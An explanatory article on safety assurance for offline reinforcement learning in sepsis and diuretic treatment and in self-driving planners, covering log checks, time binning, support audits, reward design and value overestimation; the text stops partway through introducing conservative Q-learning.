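# Assuring the safety of offline reinforcement learning in healthcare and autonomous driving

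## What it means to learn a policy from logged decisions

Offline reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer learns a rule for making a sequence of decisions from records of decisions that people or machines have already made. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines it as reinforcement learning that uses previously collected data and gathers no more, and names healthcare, education and robotics among the fields where it could automate decisions. Learning without new trials is attractive in an intensive care unit or on a motorway, where trying out a bad decision can kill someone, but the worry is that nobody has yet seen the new rule in action.

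In sepsis, an infection sets off life-threatening organ failure. Doctors raise the patient's blood pressure with intravenous fluid and, in more severe cases, with vasopressors, drugs that tighten the blood vessels. *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, a 2018 press article by Wighton from Imperial College London, reports that doctors still disagree about how much fluid to give and when to start the drugs. A self-driving car's planner, the software that picks the car's path, must decide many times a second whether to brake, hold speed or move over. In both cases an early choice changes what is possible later, and the same few terms describe them.

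### States, actions, rewards and values

The *state* is the information available to the decision-maker at one moment, such as a patient's blood pressure and laboratory results, or a car's speed and the positions of everything near it. The *action* is the dose or manoeuvre chosen in that state. The *reward* is a number that scores one step, calculated by a rule that a person has to write. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The *log* is the file of recorded states, actions and outcomes. The *behaviour policy* is the policy that the doctors or drivers in the log were following, even if nobody wrote it down. The *target policy* is the new policy that somebody wants to evaluate.

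*From Imitation to Optimization* (Guillen-Perez, 2025) gives a detailed driving example. The state holds the car's speed, acceleration and turning rate, the 15 nearest road users, 50 points along nearby lanes, the crosswalks, the intended route and the traffic light. The action is an acceleration and a steering angle. The reward adds points for progress along the route and subtracts them for uncomfortable movements and for coming within 2.5 seconds of hitting a vehicle ahead. This last penalty has the largest weight. The log consists of roughly 200,000 nine-second traffic scenes from a public dataset released by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company.

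One step's reward matters less than everything that follows from the step. The *value* of a policy, starting from a given state, is the expected sum of discounted rewards:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t}\, r_t \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $s$ is the starting state, $t$ counts the steps up to the last one, $T$, and $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is an average over everything that could happen if $\pi$ made every decision from $s$ onwards, which is needed because the same dose does not always have the same effect. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight.

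The choice of $\gamma$ greatly affects how much delayed harm counts. Guillen-Perez sets it to 0.95 with ten steps a second, so a penalty five seconds away counts for about 8% of the same penalty now. The best-known sepsis study used 0.99 with four-hour steps, so a death at the end of a three-day record keeps about 84% of its weight.

### The AI Clinician

In that study, *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) developed their policy on 17,083 admissions to five intensive care units at one Boston teaching hospital. They used 80% of these admissions for learning and the rest for choosing among candidate models, then tested the policy on 79,073 admissions to 128 other American units.

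For each patient the team cut up to 72 hours of records into 4-hour steps and extracted 48 variables, from age and existing illnesses to vital signs. A clustering algorithm sorted these snapshots into 750 types of patient condition, which served as the states. For the actions, the team divided the fluid given in each step into five levels, the lowest being none, and did the same with the highest vasopressor dose. Five times five gives 25 combinations. The only reward came at the end of the record: +100 if the patient survived to 90 days, −100 if not. (The second database had no 90-day figures, so there the team used death in hospital.)

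The team then counted how often each action had led from one state to another, discarded transitions that occurred fewer than five times, and solved for the policy with the highest value under those counts. Discarding rare transitions is a simple way to keep a policy within the log's *support*, the actions recorded often enough in a given kind of state to estimate what follows from them.

Komorowski and colleagues claimed that the treatments their system selected had, on average, a reliably higher value than those the clinicians chose. In the test hospitals, their median estimates of this value were 84.5 for the learned policy and 56.9 for the doctors, on a scale from −100 to +100. The learned policy would have given patients vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with 17% for the doctors, and it recommended less fluid on average. Mortality was lowest among patients who actually received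 doses close to the recommended ones.

With +100 for survival and −100 for death, a score of 84.5 corresponds to at most about 8% of patients dying, whereas 16.4% of the patients in the test records died in hospital. The estimate therefore implies roughly halving mortality in a disease where, by the team's own account, 10 to 15 years of attempts at new treatments had failed. Wighton's article also reported that the system matched or beat the doctors' decision 98% of the time. These figures all came from old records, and nobody had yet treated a patient on the system's advice. After outside researchers questioned the evaluation, the team published a fuller account, *Understanding the artificial intelligence clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*.

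### Four ways to learn, often mixed

The simplest way to learn from a log is to copy it. *Behaviour cloning* treats each recorded action as the right answer and trains a model to reproduce it, without using a reward. The cloned policy also reproduces the bad habits of the people it copies. Its errors accumulate because, in driving, a small error puts the car slightly off any path that a human took, which makes the next prediction worse.

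Offline reinforcement learning starts from the same log and adds a reward, so the policy can favour recorded decisions that turned out well over those that turned out badly. Online reinforcement learning replaces the fixed log with live trials. The policy acts and training continues on the results, which is hard to justify when the policy is treating septic patients.

Developers can also build a simulator from logs and train the policy in it. In a demonstration of its World Model, Waymo (2026) shows a simulation that follows a real event and then switches to generated camera and lidar images. Crashes in a simulator hurt nobody, but Selim, Cipriani and Johansson (2026) point out in *Beyond Policy Support* that errors in the simulated world can carry over into the policy.

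Published driving work often mixes these methods. Selim and colleagues, at the truck maker TRATON and KTH in Stockholm, train without a simulator, but their planner starts as a behaviour clone, keeps a cloning term in its objective throughout, and is tested mostly in simulation. *Pseudo-Expert Regularized Offline RL* (Noguchi and Yamamoto, 2025) ties its offline policy to paths derived from expert driving. Even the AI Clinician is a borderline case, since a table of transition counts is a very small simulator built from a log. *Announcing OpenGigaflow* (Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues) trains driving agents entirely on synthetic data, with no driving log. The label "reinforcement learning" on a driving paper is therefore little guide to how its policy was learned. That matters for safety because a policy learned from a log is limited by the log's coverage, while one learned in a simulator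 depends on how faithful the simulator is.

Guillen-Perez's experiment suggests that the reward adds a lot when a clone and an offline reinforcement learning policy learn from the same log. He ran both policies in closed-loop simulation, where the policy's choices change what happens next, on 1,000 unseen scenes. The best clone succeeded in 17.3% of them and collided in 31.1%. Offline reinforcement learning with the same network succeeded in 54.4% and collided in 4.1%. But this is one independent researcher's experiment, and both policies received points along the path that the recorded driver went on to take, which a car on a real road would not have.

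Selim and colleagues started from a clone that already drove well and found a much smaller gap. On the hard test set of nuPlan, a planning benchmark, with simulated traffic that reacts to the car, cloning scored 68.2, plain offline reinforcement learning 70.1, and their constrained version 72.9. On a random test set with traffic that does not react, the plain version scored slightly lower than the clone (90.7 against 92.0). Adding a reward seems to help most when the clone drives poorly, though two experiments on different benchmarks are weak evidence for that.

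### What the log leaves out

The central difficulty is that the log records only the outcome of the action taken, not what would have happened under the alternatives. Suppose a patient received fluid but no vasopressor, and died. We can estimate whether an early vasopressor would have saved her by looking at patients who received one, but only if they resembled her in every way that mattered, and doctors give vasopressors to sicker patients. If no doctor ever tried a given dose on patients in a given condition, the log contains no comparable patients. The algorithm still assigns that dose a value by extrapolation, and Noguchi and Yamamoto note that such values tend to be too high.

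Traffic makes this worse because other drivers would have reacted to a different action. In Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai compares driving in a replayed log to stepping into a video, where the surrounding cars move but don't react to the planner. If the recorded driver stayed in lane and the car behind in the next lane kept its speed, that car will keep the same speed in the replay even when the planner pulls out in front of it. The log may hold thousands of ordinary lane changes like this one, but it may hold none in which the car behind fails to slow down.

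Selim and colleagues show that the loss of support splits exactly into two parts, one for how unusual the path is by itself and one for how poorly the others' recorded movements fit with it. By measuring the second part, they can steer training away from paths that fit poorly with those movements, but they cannot infer from it what the other driver would have done.

### Giving advice and steering a car

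The AI Clinician recommends a course of treatment but does not diagnose, as IEEE Spectrum reported in 2018. It works in four-hour steps, and doctors can ignore its recommendations. *Corticosteroids in septic shock*, a review from October 2026, argues that a future decision-support tool for steroid treatment should not prescribe autonomously either.

The doctor is a safeguard, but also changes what has to be assessed. *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains*, a 2026 systematic review, covers 50 studies of AI tools that support clinicians. In the few that reported such figures, clinicians used the tools in 45% to 89% of eligible cases and overrode 12% to 38% of alerts. Patients' care therefore depends on both the software and the doctor, and logs from before the software was introduced contain no examples of decisions the two made together.

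A planner that issues a command every tenth of a second leaves no time for a person to approve each one, and it cannot take a decision back. "You have to deal with the consequences of it," Thirumalai said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). In Waymo's cars, a separate onboard software layer tests every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law, and acts as a backstop if a path fails. The car's safety then depends on both the learned policy and that layer.

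### How far these systems are in use

In hospitals the evidence is still mostly retrospective, and none of the work discussed here suggests that policies learned offline are routinely used for dosing. Of the 50 studies in the 2026 review, 38 used old records and 12 involved prospective or real-time use. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* found 8 live or prospective studies out of 20, on tasks such as spotting heart attacks, screening for hepatitis C and advising on antibiotics. Most of these tasks involve detection rather than choosing a sequence of doses. A 2025 review, *Reinforcement Learning and Its Clinical Applications Within Healthcare*, still treats safe and interpretable models as a condition for future real-time use. The AI Clinician has since reached bedside studies, but the October 2026 steroid review describes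 it as a methodological example.

Driverless cars are in daily commercial use. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) reports that Waymo passed 200 million driverless miles by August 2026 and served 13 American metropolitan areas by 1 September. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) cites state regulators' data showing 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in California in September. Waymo had roughly 4,000 cars in October and a reported plan for 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf).

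Outsiders cannot tell how much of that driving comes from offline reinforcement learning. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes reinforcement learning inside a simulator, where a learned critic helps to judge the driving. It also describes a second loop that starts from real trips, in which the critic flags poor driving and Waymo generates better alternatives to use as training data. The account covers a mixture of methods but does not give a reward function, an algorithm or a breakdown of the data. Jones (2025), in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny*, wrote that the company had revealed only "a little more" of its method. When Waymo announced its World Model, The Decoder noted in *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* that the company shared no benchmark results or independent evaluations.

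Waymo is not unusual in this. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), which accompanies a driving model with a fully open training recipe, notes that developers have traditionally kept the weights of driving models closed. NVIDIA released the weights of its Alpamayo 1, but not the 80,000 hours of training data or the recipe.

So the 200 million miles are evidence about Waymo's whole system, including its sensors, maps and validation layer, and that evidence does not carry over to offline reinforcement learning as a method. The strict version of the method has a much shorter public record on real vehicles. Selim and colleagues ran their planner on a full-size truck, which followed and interacted with other vehicles on a snow-covered test track, and they describe the evidence as qualitative.

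### Assurance and the safety case

*Assurance* means giving other people justified confidence that a system is safe enough to use. Its central document is often a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

For a sepsis adviser, the top claim might be that its advice carries no higher risk of death than current care for adults in one hospital's intensive care unit, with a doctor approving every dose. This depends on several narrower claims: the log records doses and outcomes correctly, the policy stays within the log's support, its estimated benefit holds up when developers check for hidden differences between patients, and doctors can catch a bad recommendation in time. Each narrower claim needs its own evidence, and good evidence for one cannot make up for missing evidence for another. If a neighboring hospital wants to use the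 software, or someone proposes removing the doctor, the stated use has changed and the developers must make the case again.

Waymo (2025) has published its criteria for judging whether its driving system is ready, and says it deploys a new version only after its safety framework confirms "the absence of unreasonable risk". That standard allows some risk, and Waymo itself judges whether it has been met. Waymo also insists that even billions of simulated or supervised miles cannot replace miles with no human in the car. It has an obvious interest in saying so, since it has driven more than 200 million such miles. Still, if the claim is even roughly right, logged evidence can justify the next supervised trial but not, on its own, removing the supervisor.

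## Defining the decision problem and checking the log

Before training, developers decide what counts as a state, an action, a time step and a good outcome, and which records to leave out. The algorithm learns only from the prepared log, so a mistake in these choices affects training. It usually affects evaluation too, because developers tend to use the same prepared log for both.

### Building the problem around a ward round

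Loop diuretics make the kidneys shed salt and water, and doctors give them to patients who are short of breath because fluid has collected in their lungs. *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses treatment with these drugs to demonstrate PROP-RL, a pipeline for learning treatment policies from hospital records. The log covers 36,570 stays at Michigan Medicine between 2015 and 2019, all by patients who came in through the emergency department and needed oxygen within a day.

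The team set nearly every time step to run from 6 AM to 6 AM the next day, because most ward rounds, where doctors decide the day's treatment, take place soon after 6 AM. The state comes from the previous step, and the action is whether the patient gets a loop diuretic. The policy would work as an alert. It would defer to the doctors when the choice seems to make little difference to the outcome, partly because doctors who get too many pointless alerts start ignoring all of them.

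This design is sensible, but it loses detail about dose and timing. A small tablet and a large intravenous dose count as the same action. If a patient deteriorates at 9 PM and gets a diuretic at 9:15, the log pairs that treatment with her condition before 6 AM. Lee and colleagues accept that a policy fit for use would need exact doses and shorter or more flexible intervals.

### States, dose levels and excluded patients

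PROP-RL compresses 243 numbers per patient per day into 60 types of condition. The team checked that almost every stay passed through at least two types and that a few types didn't dominate. They also used the 60 types to estimate the death rate under the doctors' own decisions in unseen records from 2019. Their estimate of 6.2% matched the real figure. A grouping that fails such a test has lost something important, but passing is weaker evidence because many different groupings could reproduce one average.

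The grouping also affects whether the policy looks beneficial. When the team relied on one grouping and one split of the data into training and validation sets, their worst policy had an estimated death rate of 7.5%, higher than the doctors' rate. When they compared several groupings over several splits, their worst policy's estimated rate was 5.7%.

Grouping doses into levels can hide dangerous doses at the top of the range. In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun and Tang (2025) set their highest fluid level at 500 ml an hour or more. A recommendation of "level 4" could therefore mean half a litre an hour or two litres, and someone must choose a specific dose before a nurse can give it. The AI Clinician's vasopressor levels record only the highest dose in each time step, so a ten-minute peak looks the same as four hours at that dose.

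Exclusions are risky when they depend on something that happens after the first decision. Sun and Tang kept only intensive care stays that lasted at least eight hours, to compare different step lengths on the same patients, and they warn that this may bias the selection. Wei, Qu and Miao (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs*, kept only sepsis patients with at least ten four-hour records. A doctor making the first decision doesn't know which patients will still be there 40 hours later. If a treatment killed some patients quickly, such a rule would remove their deaths from the log and make the treatment look safer than it is.

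Deleting rare events can do the same. The AI Clinician excludes transitions that occur fewer than five times, so if 60 patients in some condition received a dose and four of them died in the next step, the four deaths would be deleted.

### How averaging can put the effect before the cause

Nurses and doctors take measurements and change doses at irregular times, but standard algorithms are designed for decisions at regular intervals. Developers therefore usually cut the record into equal intervals, a step called binning. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) reviewed 50 healthcare studies in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* and found that 43 used binned data.

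Suppose a patient's blood glucose is normal until 8:00 AM and spikes at 9:00. A nurse raises the insulin at 9:15, and by 11:00 the glucose has fallen. If the software averages everything between 8:00 and noon into a single row, the state should describe the patient before the insulin was raised, but its glucose value already includes the fall that the insulin caused.

The recommended fix is to take the state from the previous interval, 4:00 to 8:00. This keeps the drug's effect out of the state, but it also leaves out the 9:00 spike. The row then records a normal glucose as the state, more insulin as the action, and the spike as a result of that action. An algorithm trained on many such rows could learn that insulin raises blood glucose.

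Frost and colleagues measured how often grouping records into time intervals puts a glucose reading and the insulin change that followed it in the wrong order, using records of 12,238 intensive care patients on continuous insulin. They looked for high readings followed by an increase in insulin, and low readings followed by a cut. The median delay was 14 minutes after a high reading and 8 minutes after a low one, so the reading and response usually fell in the same interval. More than 70% of the pairs were in the wrong order, and the share grew as the intervals widened from one hour to four. Averaging also hid dangerous readings. For example, a glucose of 3 mmol/L, which is too low, and one of 9 average to a healthy 6.

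To test how this affects a policy, the team simulated a trial with 30 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes. The American drug regulator accepts the simulator as a substitute for animal studies. The team changed it so that the time between decisions varied at random from 10 minutes to 2 hours. A competent but imperfect controller acted as the clinician and generated a log of 10 million transitions. The team then made four versions of this log, one with the natural timing and three with a decision every 10 minutes, 2 hours or 4 hours. On each version they trained a behaviour clone and two offline reinforcement learning algorithms, 50 times each, and tested the resulting policies on virtual patients kept out of training.

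When trained on natural timing, both offline reinforcement learning algorithms clearly beat the controller that produced the log. Every policy trained on four-hour intervals did worse than the controller, and up to 60% worse than the policies trained on natural timing.

The team used fitted Q-evaluation, which trains a separate model on the log to predict a policy's value. The more worrying result is that, on the binned logs, this method predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved. Developers who had only the binned log would have seen a large predicted improvement and might have started a clinical trial because of it. Predictions from the 10-minute version were fairly accurate, but most policies trained on it still failed to beat the controller. Frost and colleagues suggest that these policies had learned to expect a chance to correct the dose every 10 minutes, which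 they didn't get.

The 60% figure should not be applied to sepsis. The simulator tracks only a few variables, and its decision times are random, whereas real nurses come sooner when a patient gets worse. The reversed pairs are harder to dismiss because they come from real patients.

Frost and colleagues recommend keeping the real gaps between decisions. If $\Delta t$ is the time until the next decision, the algorithm scores the current one as

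$$r + \gamma^{\Delta t}\, V(s')$$

where $r$ is the discounted reward collected during the gap, $s'$ is the state at the next decision and $V(s')$ is its value. A two-hour gap then discounts the future more than a ten-minute gap does. Only one of the 50 studies in their review modelled irregular timing explicitly.

### Do shorter steps help in sepsis?

Sun and Tang tested time steps of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours on the same 18,377 intensive care stays, 5.9% of which ended in death. They scaled the fluid levels to the length of the step and evaluated each policy on test data divided into steps of all four lengths. They scored survival as 100 and death as 0, so a policy's value is roughly its expected survival rate in per cent, and the doctors' policy had a value of 94.1.

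The table gives results for their more stable training method on test data divided into one-hour and four-hour steps. *Effective sample size* is the number of equally weighted cases that would carry as much information as the log reweighted towards the new policy's choices.

| Step used in training | Value, 1-hour data | Effective sample size | Value, 4-hour data | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
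| 1 hour | 95.8 | 48 | 94.9 | 163 |
| 2 hours | 96.3 | 47 | 94.9 | 163 |
| 4 hours | 97.6 | 26 | 94.9 | 162 |
| 8 hours | 93.3 | 50 | 94.4 | 144 |

Sun and Tang conclude that one-hour and two-hour steps were the most stable and gave the best overall performance. They discount the high score of 97.6 because its effective sample size fell below their cutoff of 40. The evidence for short steps is weak. The test set holds about 2,750 stays, but an effective sample size of 48 amounts to about three deaths at this death rate. The 95% interval for the one-hour policy, 93.5 to 97.9, includes the doctors' value. The policies are nearly indistinguishable on four-hour data, and the ranking changed with a second training method.

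Shorter steps have a drawback too, because they give the policy more chances to differ from the doctors, which leaves fewer comparable records. So neither study supports a universal step length. The defensible choice is to start from the times when people actually made decisions, and then check whether the recommendations stay the same when the step length changes.

### Counting what the log supports

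A support audit starts with a table that has one row for each type of state and one column for each action. Each cell should show the number of decisions, different patients and bad outcomes. Counting patients matters because, in a log with four-hour time steps, one patient can fill 18 rows of the log with much the same treatment. The developer then marks each recommendation of the target policy that falls in a cell with little data.

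How many patients a cell needs depends on the harm in question. If $n$ similar patients received a dose and none died, the highest death rate $p$ that is still plausible at 95% confidence solves

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

For 5 patients, $p$ is about 45%, and for 300 it is about 1%. A minimum count of five therefore screens out pure guesses but provides almost no evidence of safety.

PROP-RL does well on this test where it matters most, in the patient types where its policy goes against the majority of doctors. There are only two such types out of 60. Doctors gave a diuretic in 454 of 1,326 daily windows for one type and in 568 of 1,614 for the other, so the log has hundreds of examples of both choices for each.

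Other logs are far more lopsided. *Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Treatment Optimization Applications* (Nambiar, Ghosh et al., 2023) uses a log of 1.3 million outpatient visits by people with type 2 diabetes in Singapore, with 13 possible treatment decisions. The most common decision was made in 64.0% of visits and the rarest in 0.01%, a ratio of 6,400 to 1. The rarest decision was therefore made in about 130 visits, which would leave about two per group if they were spread over 60 types of patient. In the paper's sepsis log, the most common of 25 dose combinations made up 27.1% of records and the rarest 1.9%, a ratio of about 14 to 1, so the diabetes ratio should not be quoted for intensive care.

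Frequent choices are not always good ones. In the diabetes log, the most common decision was to change nothing, which doctors did in 51.2% of the visits where the patient's long-term blood sugar was above target. Nambiar and colleagues think short consultations or lack of expertise explain some of these decisions. A policy that stays close to the log would also often change nothing at such visits.

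The researchers copied rare decisions in the training data, by a factor of up to 776 in the most aggressive version. The estimated value of the policy rose from 3.7 to 5.7, and it recommended stronger treatment far more often when blood sugar was too high. But its compliance with a rule against starting one class of drugs in patients over 70 fell from 98.7% to 93.1%, compared with 98.1% for the doctors. The audit has to use the original counts, because copying visits adds no patients.

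Driving logs have the largest gaps in the situations that matter most for safety. The log in Guillen-Perez's experiment covers about 500 hours, or 15,000 miles at an average of 30 miles an hour. If ordinary drivers crashed once every 500,000 miles, a log of that length would contain 0.03 crashes on average, so it would probably contain none.

Recoveries are scarce in the log for a related reason. Competent drivers seldom let a car drift halfway into the next lane, so they rarely have to steer back from there. A learned policy may reach such positions much more often because its small errors add up. Recording more ordinary trips mostly adds steady driving. Developers need to search for near misses, or stage them on a test track, and then count those cases separately.

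### Rewards that leave out a harm

The simplest medical reward, like the AI Clinician's, is sparse, meaning that it comes only at the end, based on whether the patient survived. It is hard to game, and everyone agrees that survival matters. But it gives a single score to a whole series of decisions, and survival depends heavily on how ill the patient was on arrival.

PROP-RL's reward also ignores every injury short of death, because it counts only whether the patient died or left hospital alive. Lee and colleagues mention that poor use of diuretics is linked to acute kidney injury and electrolyte disturbances. In the two patient types where the policy disagrees with most doctors, it always recommends a diuretic. These patients are slightly older and have mild kidney impairment, which Lee and colleagues suggest may explain why the doctors withheld the drug. They estimate that following the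 policy would reduce deaths among patients who passed through these types from 3.8% to 2.2%. That may be right, but a patient who goes home with damaged kidneys earns the same reward as one who recovers fully.

Proxy rewards score an intermediate measurement that usually tracks the real goal. They give the algorithm more to learn from, but someone has to decide how much each outcome counts relative to the others. Nambiar and colleagues gave +1 when a diabetes patient's long-term blood sugar reached its target, −2 for an episode of dangerously low blood sugar and −4 for a complication or death. This reward penalizes the main harm of overtreatment, but it also implies that, before discounting, four visits on target make up for one death. Few doctors would accept that trade-off if asked about it explicitly.

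If a driving reward's only safety term concerns the vehicle ahead, the car incurs no penalty for pulling out so sharply that the driver behind has to brake hard. Replaying a log doesn't reveal this fault, because the recorded vehicles don't react to the car. It helps to ask clinicians or safety drivers to list the harms they worry about, and then check that a reward term or a separate limit on actions covers each one.

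### Rewards that go missing for a reason

Patients who feel worse may skip the follow-up questionnaire that supplies the reward. The remaining scores then come mostly from people who are doing well, and the treatment looks better than it is. Adjusting for the patient's recorded state and treatment doesn't solve this, because the chance of a missing score depends on the score itself.

Wei and colleagues used records of 13,943 sepsis patients to test how much missing rewards distort estimates of a policy's value. Their reward was the improvement in the SOFA score, a standard measure of organ failure. They hid some of the rewards, making bad results more likely to be missing, and compared the resulting estimates with one from the complete data. With 20% of rewards hidden, the estimate was 2.94 from the complete data and 4.54 when the gaps were ignored. With 80% hidden, the figures were 2.32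 and 11.76. The complete-data estimate changes because the policy being tested lowers doses when the last reward is missing. Filling the gaps with predictions from the remaining rewards raised the estimates further, to 6.22 and 20.02.

The team's own method infers a missing reward from the patient's next recorded state. It came very close with 20% of rewards hidden (2.99), but with 80% hidden it gave 4.98, more than double the reference. The test also favoured the method, because the recorded state included the SOFA score, so the next state should have revealed much of the missing reward. Blood tests will reveal less when the reward is a questionnaire about quality of life. The bias can also go in the opposite direction, for instance if doctors order more tests for patients who are deteriorating. Developers should therefore first tabulate missing rewards by action and by severity of illness,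 then check how the result changes if the missing outcomes were mostly bad.

### When the log already contains the policy's influence

Once doctors start to receive recommendations from a policy, the next log includes decisions that the software influenced. Few clinical policies have reached this stage. Only three of the 50 studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed included a prospective trial in humans.

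The first effect is narrower support. In the larger of PROP-RL's two disputed patient types, doctors withheld the diuretic in 1,046 of 1,614 windows. If they came to follow the policy's advice to give it in 95% of windows, a new log of the same size would contain about 80 untreated windows. These would also be unusual, since they would come from cases where a doctor saw a strong reason to refuse. A developer checking whether the advice was right would have lost most of the comparison group.

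Deployment also changes what agreement with doctors means. Komorowski and colleagues found the lowest mortality among patients whose doses matched their system's choices. Those patients' doctors had never seen the choices, so the match was at least independent of the software. After deployment, a doctor may agree because she is following the system's recommendation. A rising rate of agreement could then mean that the policy is good, or only that staff have stopped questioning it. Training the next version on this log would reinforce the first version's mistakes.

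In a driverless fleet, software makes every driving decision in the log, so the developer can record the exact probability of each manoeuvre being chosen. Hospitals can only estimate such probabilities for treatments. But if the planner always takes its top-ranked manoeuvre, the log has no record of how the alternatives would have turned out, however many miles the fleet drives.

Besides the doctor's final action, the log should include the software version, the recommendation, and whether and when the doctor saw it. It also helps to ask doctors what treatment they intend to give before showing them the recommendation, at least in a sample of cases. Records from before deployment, or from wards without the software, are still useful for comparison and should stay separate.

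### Results that should stop the project

Developers should set the thresholds for these checks before they see any policy's estimated benefit. Each of the following is a reason to stop and either redefine the problem or collect better data.

- The original timestamps show that some states contain measurements taken after the action, or that most readings share an interval with the treatment they triggered.
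- The recommendations or the sign of the estimated benefit change when the time step is halved or doubled.
- The value estimated for the doctors' or drivers' own behaviour does not match what happened in unseen records.
- The benefit disappears after removing recommendations that too few different patients, or too few independent driving scenes, support.
- No candidate policy reaches the minimum effective sample size. PROP-RL required 10% of the validation set, and without the step that defers to doctors, no policy met it.
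- An exclusion depends on later events, and putting the excluded cases back reverses the result.
- Clinicians or safety drivers name a serious harm that neither the reward nor a separate limit covers.
- Plausible assumptions about the missing rewards turn the benefit into a loss.
- Nobody can tell which decisions in the log people made after seeing the software's advice.

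## Training: why values are overestimated and how algorithms restrain the policy

Even when a log passes all these checks, training can produce a policy whose estimated value is far too high, because the algorithm tends to choose the actions whose values it overestimates most. Several families of algorithms reduce this error by keeping the policy close to the recorded decisions.

### How the maximum favours lucky errors

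Most of these algorithms learn a function $Q(s,a)$, the expected sum of discounted rewards after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on. Q-learning, the classic method, starts from rough guesses and corrects them one recorded step at a time. If a patient in state $s$ received dose $a$, earned reward $r$ and moved to state $s'$, the update is

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,Q(s,a) + \eta\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right)$$

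The learning rate $\eta$, between 0 and 1, controls how far the old estimate moves towards the new one. The reward and the next state come from the log, but the algorithm takes the maximum over its estimates for every possible next dose $a'$, including doses that no doctor ever gave in $s'$.

Suppose each of those estimates is right on average but a little off by chance. The highest one probably belongs to an action whose error happened to be positive. If all the actions have the same true value $q$ and their errors are $\varepsilon_{a'}$, then

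$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a'}\,(q + \varepsilon_{a'})\right] = q + \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a'} \varepsilon_{a'}\right] > q$$

Suppose 25 actions are equally good, the same number as the AI Clinician's dose combinations, and their value estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The largest error will be about 1.97 on average. The update passes this error back to the previous step, where taking the maximum of another 25 estimates adds another 1.97. Over the 18 four-hour steps of a three-day record, the error can add up to about 35, or between 32 and 33 with a discount factor of 0.99. Certain death and certain survival are 200 points apart on the AI Clinician's scale, so an error of 35 points would look like a 17.5-percentage-point reduction in mortality, even though choosing among equally good actions has no real benefit.

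In practice, similar doses tend to have similar errors, which makes the total overestimate smaller, and an action that is truly much better will usually be chosen for its true value rather than its error. But a standard deviation of 1 is optimistic. If a developer valued a dose by averaging the +100 and −100 outcomes of five patients with a 16% death rate, the standard error would be about 33. Reducing it to 1 would take about 5,400 patients for each dose in each type of state.

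An algorithm that can run new trials corrects such errors as it learns. The policy tries the overrated dose, the result is worse than predicted, and the estimate falls. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) point out in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* that optimistic estimates can even be useful there, because they lead the policy to try unfamiliar actions. An algorithm trained on a fixed log never observes the worse result, so the error stays.

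### Good decisions in the log are no protection

Fujimoto and colleagues use the term *extrapolation error* for unrealistic values that an algorithm assigns to unfamiliar combinations of state and action. They demonstrated it with a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forward. One agent learned by controlling the robot. A second agent trained with the same algorithm on the same records but never controlled the robot during training, and it did much worse in every trial.

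They then trained an agent on a million steps recorded from an expert. The agent soon began to prefer actions that the expert did not take, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn the task. A hospital log from excellent doctors can also be unsafe to learn from. If it records only good decisions, it has no examples of what bad ones lead to, so the agent has no data to correct an inflated estimate for a bad dose.

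The problem also occurs outside robotics. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reports that, on Atari games, existing algorithms trained on a fixed log did worse than the policy that produced the log.

### Batch-constrained Q-learning

The most direct remedy is to take the maximum only over actions that the log contains for the next state. In Fujimoto and colleagues' batch-constrained Q-learning, the update becomes

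$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,Q(s,a) + \eta\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'\,:\,(s',a') \in \mathcal{D}} Q(s',a')\right)$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the log. They prove that this finds the best policy that uses only recorded pairs of state and action. Starting from any recorded state, that policy does at least as well as the behaviour policy.

The proof requires a log of unbroken sequences and a deterministic world, where the same action in the same state always has the same result. In such a world, one example is enough to learn what an action does in a given state. Patients are less predictable, so one patient surviving a very high dose doesn't show that the dose is safe. Yet the constraint as written treats a dose given once as fully supported. Requiring a minimum number of examples, such as the AI Clinician's five transitions, is a crude fix.

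When states and doses are continuous, the log almost never contains the same state-dose pair twice. The practical version therefore trains a model to generate actions that resemble the recorded ones. The model generates $n$ candidates for each state, a second network adjusts each by at most $\Phi$, and the policy takes the candidate with the highest estimated value. With $n = 1$ and $\Phi = 0$, the policy is roughly a behaviour clone. As both grow, the method approaches ordinary Q-learning and the overestimation returns.

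Settings between these extremes can work well. In one test, the learned policy clearly outperformed a demonstrator that acted at random 30% of the time and added noise to its other actions. Plain cloning was still better on the expert's log.

### Conservative Q-learning

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) keeps every action available but lowers the values of those that the log doesn't support. Guillen-Perez, whose driving experiment used this method, writes the training objective as

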